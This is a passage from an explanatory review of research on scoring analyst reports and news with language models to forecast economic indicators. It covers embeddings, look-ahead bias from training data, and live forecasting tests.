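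### From counting words to scoring meaning

A person would call this invented sentence optimistic: "The panic of last autumn has passed, and we doubt that growth will slow again." A recent language model would almost certainly classify it the same way. The program that calculates RSS scores it as gloomy, because it contains two anxiety words, "panic" and "doubt", and no excitement words. Nyman's negation rule doesn't change the score, because the sentence contains none of his six negating words.

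The simplest way to use a model is to give it each report with a question, such as "Does this text imply higher or lower growth?" If the model's answer is "higher" for 50 of a month's 111 reports, "lower" for 30 and "neither" for 31, the index is (50 − 30) / 111, or +0.18. In an early example, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to answer questions of this kind on 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021. The questions covered GDP, consumer prices, unemployment and share prices, among other things.

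The other way is to use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the invented sentence got 0.6 and −0.2, while "Panic is spreading and growth will slow" got −0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting the second number from the first gives +0.8 for the optimistic sentence and −0.8 for the gloomy one, although both contain the word "panic".

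Real embeddings have a thousand numbers or more, and a regression needs many examples with known outcomes to find a weight for each. The broker archive covers only 37 months, so it would supply too few if the outcome were the monthly change in consumer confidence. Researchers who study companies have far more examples, because each report has its own outcome, such as the company's later profits.

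The question a researcher asks the model determines what the index measures. A model asked to judge growth will score a report on a recession as negative, even if the analyst writes calmly. Its index will therefore probably follow published data more closely than one built from the London group's word lists, which leave out words such as "recession". To test conviction narrative theory, a researcher would have to ask the model whether the writer sounds anxious or excited.

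### Evidence from reports on companies

Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, matched 1.1 million reports from 1998 to 2023 with the earnings forecasts that the same brokers issued at the same time. Ke deleted all numbers from each report and used a version of Meta's Llama model to convert the remaining text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The deletion ensured that the embedding could not simply repeat the forecast. In out-of-sample tests, the embeddings accounted for 8% to 30% of the variation in the analysts' errors, depending on the forecast horizon. The latest forecast revision, the usual predictor of such errors, did not explain this result.

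Even in-sample, the tone of the Federal Reserve's Greenbooks explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in errors in growth forecasts. But Ke had hundreds of thousands of forecasts to learn from, and a full embedding contains much more information than a single tone score.

The text of a report can predict the error in its forecast even when the analyst is hiding nothing. Ke's example is an analyst who is usually too optimistic when a company launches a product. A regression can detect that the phrase "new product launch" tends to come before disappointing profits. Ke also found that analysts' short-term forecasts react too little to most kinds of information, while their long-term forecasts react too much to news about the wider economy, business operations and management. A possible reason for the overreaction is that people remember stories better than statistics, and reports describe these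 three subjects mostly in words.

Commercial pressure could also make errors predictable, but it is somewhat less likely to be the main cause because the text predicted errors equally well for large and small brokers, and for experienced and inexperienced analysts. Ke doesn't rule it out.

Analysts also seem to change their words before they change their numbers. Kim and Lim summarise *Vague Knowledge*, a 2025 study by Kerry Xiao and Amy Zang, which found that analysts tended to raise a target price after writing a more positive report. This held after Xiao and Zang accounted for any change to the target in the report itself. They argue that some information is at first too vague to express as a number, so analysts put it into words before they include it in their forecasts.

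Kim and Lim tested a similar idea on their own collection of reports. They had a language model answer ten questions about each report, such as whether the analyst expected earnings to grow or industry conditions to improve. The model scored each answer from −3 to +3, or left it blank if the report didn't discuss the subject. Kim and Lim then used the scores to predict whether the analyst's next target price would be higher, lower or unchanged. The table gives their average results for 27 quarters from 2020 to 2026, on the scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

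| Information used | Raise or no change | Cut or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revision and industry | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| The same, plus Loughran-McDonald word counts | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| The same, plus the model's ten scores | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| The same, plus an embedding of 1,024 numbers | 0.658 | 0.630 |

Both uses of a language model forecast slightly better than the word list. The model has a much larger advantage at recognising what an analyst has just done. When Kim and Lim tried to tell reports that raised the target price from reports that cut it, the ten scores reached 0.859 and the word list only 0.740. The advantage in forecasting is presumably smaller because most of what will change an analyst's mind hasn't happened yet when the report is written.

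The model also gave a sentence of evidence for each score, which lets a user check that the report contains a relevant passage but doesn't prove that the passage determined the score. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) compared a model's explanations with the concepts active inside it and concluded that the explanations didn't reliably show how it reached its answers.

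In another test, Lv used embeddings to explain how share prices reacted to reports between 2015 and 2023. For reports that changed the target price, the size of the change accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the reaction, the text for 17.7%, and both together for 20.9%. If the two contained entirely different information, the combined figure would be about 34%. So most, but not all, of what investors learned from the text was also in the target-price change.

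*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* examines returns further ahead, over the following twelve months. Lv ranked shares by the return that the embeddings predicted. Buying the top-ranked shares and betting against the bottom-ranked ones would have earned 1.04% a month from 2005 to 2023, or 0.68% after adjusting for well-known patterns in share returns. Most of the predictive power came from reports that were negative about the near future but positive about the long term. A single tone score can't represent this combination because the good and bad words partly cancel out.

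### From companies to the whole economy

None of these studies combines the reports into a forecast of the whole economy, and their results may not apply to one. Much of what analysts write is about one company's advantage over another. If a report correctly predicts that one carmaker will take customers from a rival, it helps to forecast both companies' profits but not total car sales.

The sample also shrinks, because Kim and Lim's 41,640 reports cover 116 months and a monthly index made from them would have at most 116 values. The average score on their question about industry conditions comes closest to such an index. It was −0.43 in 2019, fell to −1.25 in April 2020 and rose to +0.41 in 2021. The fall shows that the score responds to the economy, but not that it gives early warning, because everybody already knew about the pandemic by April 2020. A researcher could easily put this series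 into the equation that Nyman and Ormerod used for the Michigan index.

*Measuring Economic Sentiment from Open-Ended Survey Comments Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a model based on BERT to score comments that Swiss firms wrote in business surveys. The resulting index estimated current GDP at least as well as traditional indicators did.

### Twenty-seven million Swiss articles

The most direct comparison between a language model and a word list is *Measuring economic outlook in the news* (Beck, Eckert and colleagues, 2026), published by the Swiss National Bank. It uses about 27 million German and French articles from 159 Swiss news outlets, from January 1999 to November 2025. A small language model turned each article into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A second model, trained on articles whose newspaper section was known, then picked out the 3.1 million about the economy.

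To find the weights for optimism, Beck and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 256 artificial articles, half clearly optimistic about the economy and half clearly pessimistic, instead of labeling real ones by hand. They fitted a regression to tell the two groups apart from their embeddings. Because the regression had four times as many weights as there were articles, they used a method that keeps the weights small. They then applied the regression to the real articles, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1, and combined the scores by month.

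The forecasting equation predicts growth over the past year from the last published growth figure and the index. Beck and colleagues estimated it with an expanding window and compared its average error with that of the same equation without the index. A ratio of 0.88 means the index reduced the average error by 12%.

| Added to past growth | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
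| Language-model news index | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Word list, same articles | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Survey of purchasing managers in manufacturing | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Consumer sentiment survey | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The p-values for the news index are between 0.03 and 0.06, while none of the word list's gains is significant. The word list was a German translation of the one that Barbaglia and colleagues used on American newspapers, and translating it may have made it less accurate. The gap is still large for two methods applied to the same articles.

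The advantage over the purchasing managers' survey is much smaller, and Beck and colleagues don't directly test whether it could be due to chance. They also run a regression that includes this survey, consumer sentiment, the word list and an index of policy uncertainty. The news index keeps a significant weight one and two quarters ahead, with or without the pandemic years. For the current quarter, it is significant only when those years are excluded. This regression is in-sample, so it is weaker evidence than the forecasts.

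Most of the improvement came during the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calmer years, the index often did not improve forecasts based on past growth, much like the indices from British and American newspapers. Beck and colleagues also appear to use revised GDP figures instead of those available when the forecasts would have been made.

They estimate that running their method on rented computers would cost about $100, compared with more than $30,000 to have GPT-4o read every article. An outside company's model handles only the artificial articles, so a bank can keep its own archive on its own machines. That would suit broker reports, which banks may not want an outside company to process.

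### Growth and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*

In *Parsing the pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put their questions directly to language models. They began with about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from January 2000 to April 2025. Using GPT-4.1 mini on short summaries, they selected 47,000 articles with a clear message about American growth and 28,000 about inflation. They then used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each article implied a rise or a fall, and whether demand or supply was the cause. They checked 300 of the classifications by hand and found the wrong direction in fewer than 2%.

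Kwon and colleagues calculate the growth index by subtracting the number of negative judgements from the number of positive ones. They don't divide by the number of articles, so the index moves further when the newspaper writes more about the economy. They chose a single newspaper partly to keep the number of articles steady, but if coverage grows in a crisis, the index will fall further than the tone of the articles alone would justify.

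They tested the indices out of sample on roughly the second half of the period, against two simple benchmarks that use only an indicator's own past values. The first benchmark predicts one month ahead and feeds the result back into the same equation until it reaches the target month. The second uses a separate equation for each horizon. The table shows how much the text reduced the typical error.

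| Indicator | Months ahead | Gain over repeated equation | Gain over separate equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (payrolls) | 6 | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Chicago Fed activity index | 24 | 78.4% | 1.5% |
| Consumer prices | 6 | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| Consumer prices | 24 | −31.4% | −0.5% |

The 78.4% gain is due more to a weak benchmark than to the text. The benchmark repeats an equation 24 times, which magnifies small mistakes. If the equation multiplies last month's value by 1.05 when the true multiplier is below 1, the forecast grows to more than three times its starting value. On average, the repeated equation missed the Chicago index by 5.15 points and the separate equation missed it by 0.84. Adding the text reduced the separate equation's average error to 0.82.

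The gains for inflation up to six months ahead are more convincing, at between 7% and 16% relative to the separate equations for all four measures of prices, compared with mostly 2% to 7% for growth over the same horizons. Kwon and colleagues don't report significance tests for these gains or compare the model with a word list. They also didn't include other economic data in the benchmarks, and doing so removed most of the gains from word lists in the British newspaper study. They acknowledge that their indices may partly repeat the statistics that journalists write about.

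### When the training data include the outcome

Suppose an article from early 2007 reports that a mortgage lender in California has stopped taking applications. Many readers at the time would have thought this minor news. A model from 2025 was trained on many accounts of the crash that followed, so it may well classify the article as a sign of lower growth. An index made from such classifications would seem to predict the crisis.

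A language model trained on text written after the forecast date can introduce look-ahead bias, which is harder to detect than the bias from using later economic data. It can occur even when a researcher follows the expanding-window procedure correctly. The model may have memorised the outcome, such as the growth rate in 2008. It may also have learned which words turned out to matter, which would improve its forecasts even if the date were withheld. Word lists can also reflect later knowledge, but a list of 150 words can contain very little of it.

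Hindsight from the language model's training is probably less of a problem for Beck and colleagues than for Kwon and colleagues. Beck and colleagues don't use GDP to fit the regression that measures optimism, and an embedding represents a text without predicting the future. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their artificial articles after the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the pessimistic ones may reflect both. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini each article in a separate session, which stops information from passing between articles but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

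Training on text about later events doesn't always improve a model's forecasts. Chen and colleagues gave a model news from 2008 and had it predict short-term interest rates on US government debt. It predicted a rise, although professional forecasters correctly expected a fall and the Federal Reserve's rate cuts are well documented. This shows that a model can fail to use information from its training, but researchers can't assume that it will.

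### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Xin Gao and others in which such instructions only partly suppressed the model's use of later facts. A researcher can check for memorised text by giving a model the beginning of an old headline and asking for the rest. *Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a test, which used 10,000 financial headlines and told the model not to use later information.

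Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, combined a cutoff date with an unpublished target. They had GPT-5.4 play finance chiefs who answered a survey between 2002 and 2025, and estimate how optimistic each had been about the American economy. The model couldn't have memorised the individual answers, though it could have learned what was happening to the economy at the time. As a check, they looked at the early 2020 survey, which had a cutoff of February 14, and found no sign of the coming pandemic in the model's estimates. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because it covers a single quarter. The model was also given many of the finance chiefs' earlier answers and told to rely on them heavily, which alone would have kept its estimates steady.

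Another remedy is to hide names and dates. Kim and Lim hid company names and target prices, and their results hardly changed. But the rest of a text often identifies the company. In their own example, a report on the chipmaker Nvidia, the masked text still mentions record results for the semiconductor industry and a coming speech at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. Masking is even harder for a whole economy, because removing every phrase that could identify the autumn of 2008 would leave little of the economic news.

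A more thorough solution is to use a model that learned only from text available at the time. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) cites work by Bryan Kelly and colleagues from the same year on building larger models of this type. A test starting in 2005 would need one model trained on text up to 2004, another on text up to 2005, and so on. The early models would have less text to learn from and probably interpret reports less accurately, so a poor result could mean either that the reports contain no signal or that the model failed to detect it.

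Researchers can also test an existing model only on the period after its training data end. Lv did this with four models, whose data ended between December 2018 and March 2023. The trading strategy earned between 1.76% and 5.28% a month in these later periods, more than the 1.04% over the whole sample. If memorised outcomes had produced the original result, the returns should have fallen. However, the newest model had only about nine months of later data, so its result could easily be luck.

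Lv gives another argument against memorisation. If the model were identifying companies and using memorised information about their later success, it should do best with passages that describe the company and its industry. Those passages did not produce a significant return after the usual adjustments.

Testing only on later data is much less practical for economic growth. Even a model whose training ended in 2018 leaves only about 31 quarters up to autumn 2026, while testing the broker index on US growth would require around 90. A researcher also could not fairly repeat the original Michigan test by giving the old reports to a current model, because every Michigan reading from 2012 and 2013 is on the internet.

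### Sixteen indicators, forecast live

Only a live test removes the problem completely, because nobody can train a model on a figure that doesn't exist yet. Zhao and colleagues tested four language models that searched the web and updated their forecasts of 16 US indicators every hour until each official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The timing matters because, within a day of a release, GPT-5 had found the published figures and was repeating them as forecasts.

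To combine indicators with different units, they used share prices. Over 2010 to 2025, an inflation figure one standard deviation above the consensus lowered American share prices by about 0.11% within half an hour. If a model forecasts inflation half a standard deviation above Bloomberg's consensus, its forecast therefore implies a fall of about 0.06%. The consensus itself always implies no change. Zhao and colleagues compared these implied moves with the actual ones and calculated

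score = (C − M) / (C + M)

where C is the sum of squared errors for the consensus and M is the sum for the model. A positive score means that the model did better.

GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring +0.004, which means its squared errors were about 0.8% smaller. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the last forecast before each release with the five most recent ones, the average score was −0.010, also a tie. The other three models did somewhat worse than the consensus. Share prices move for reasons unrelated to the new figure, so even perfect forecasts would score well below +1, and small differences between models are hard to interpret.

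The models tied with the consensus overall, but their results differed widely between indicators. They tended to beat the consensus on production and housing, and to lose to it on inflation and consumer spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that models that search the web were copying other forecasts. The models' final forecasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 standard deviations of its past errors, and they didn't move closer to it as the release approached.

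The team also simulated hourly bets on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. On GDP, three of the four models earned more than bets based on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's forecast would have, but less than bets based on the New York Federal Reserve's. This is weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests, because 1,423 of GPT-5's bets depended on a single GDP figure.

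In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried a different design with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 working alone and +0.020 as a team, in which one copy did the research and another checked it independently. The single model's forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.97 standard deviations on average, while the actual figures differed by only 0.62, and it got the direction right 38% of the time. The team's forecasts differed by 0.26 and got the direction right 54% of the time. Two months of releases are too few to show that the team beats economists, but the result suggests that a forecaster with a weak signal should stay close to the consensus. All of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

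The live test provides little evidence about the wording of reports, because GPT-5 worked mostly from published data, as an economist would. When Zhao and colleagues examined the reasons that GPT-5 gave for its forecasts in the summer of 2026, 62% of its citations were to official statistical sources. To test broker reports, a researcher would have to limit the model to the reports and record its forecast before each release. Confirming a hit rate of 60% would take about 150 months if the model forecast only the Michigan index. Forecasting many indicators at once, as Zhao and colleagues do, would shorten this period, but less than proportionally to the number of indicators if some respond to the same events.
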